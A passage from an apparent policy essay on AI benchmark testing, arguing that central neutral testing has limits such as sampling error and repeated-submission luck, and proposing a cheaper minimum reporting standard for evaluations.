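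A neutral tester doesn't remove sampling error, and hidden test items may still differ from the tasks a reader cares about. NIST's *FAQs* warns that users should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks. A common set-up can also favour one model over another. If developers may submit many versions of a model and see each score, the best score will be partly luck even though the data are secret, so NIST should also publish the number of submissions.

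Central testing is worth the expense for a few important tasks, especially where the items must stay secret. But developers, hospitals and researchers run far too many tests on their own problems for one body to repeat. The minimum report is a cheaper solution for those tests, and it would also make AITE's own results easier to use.
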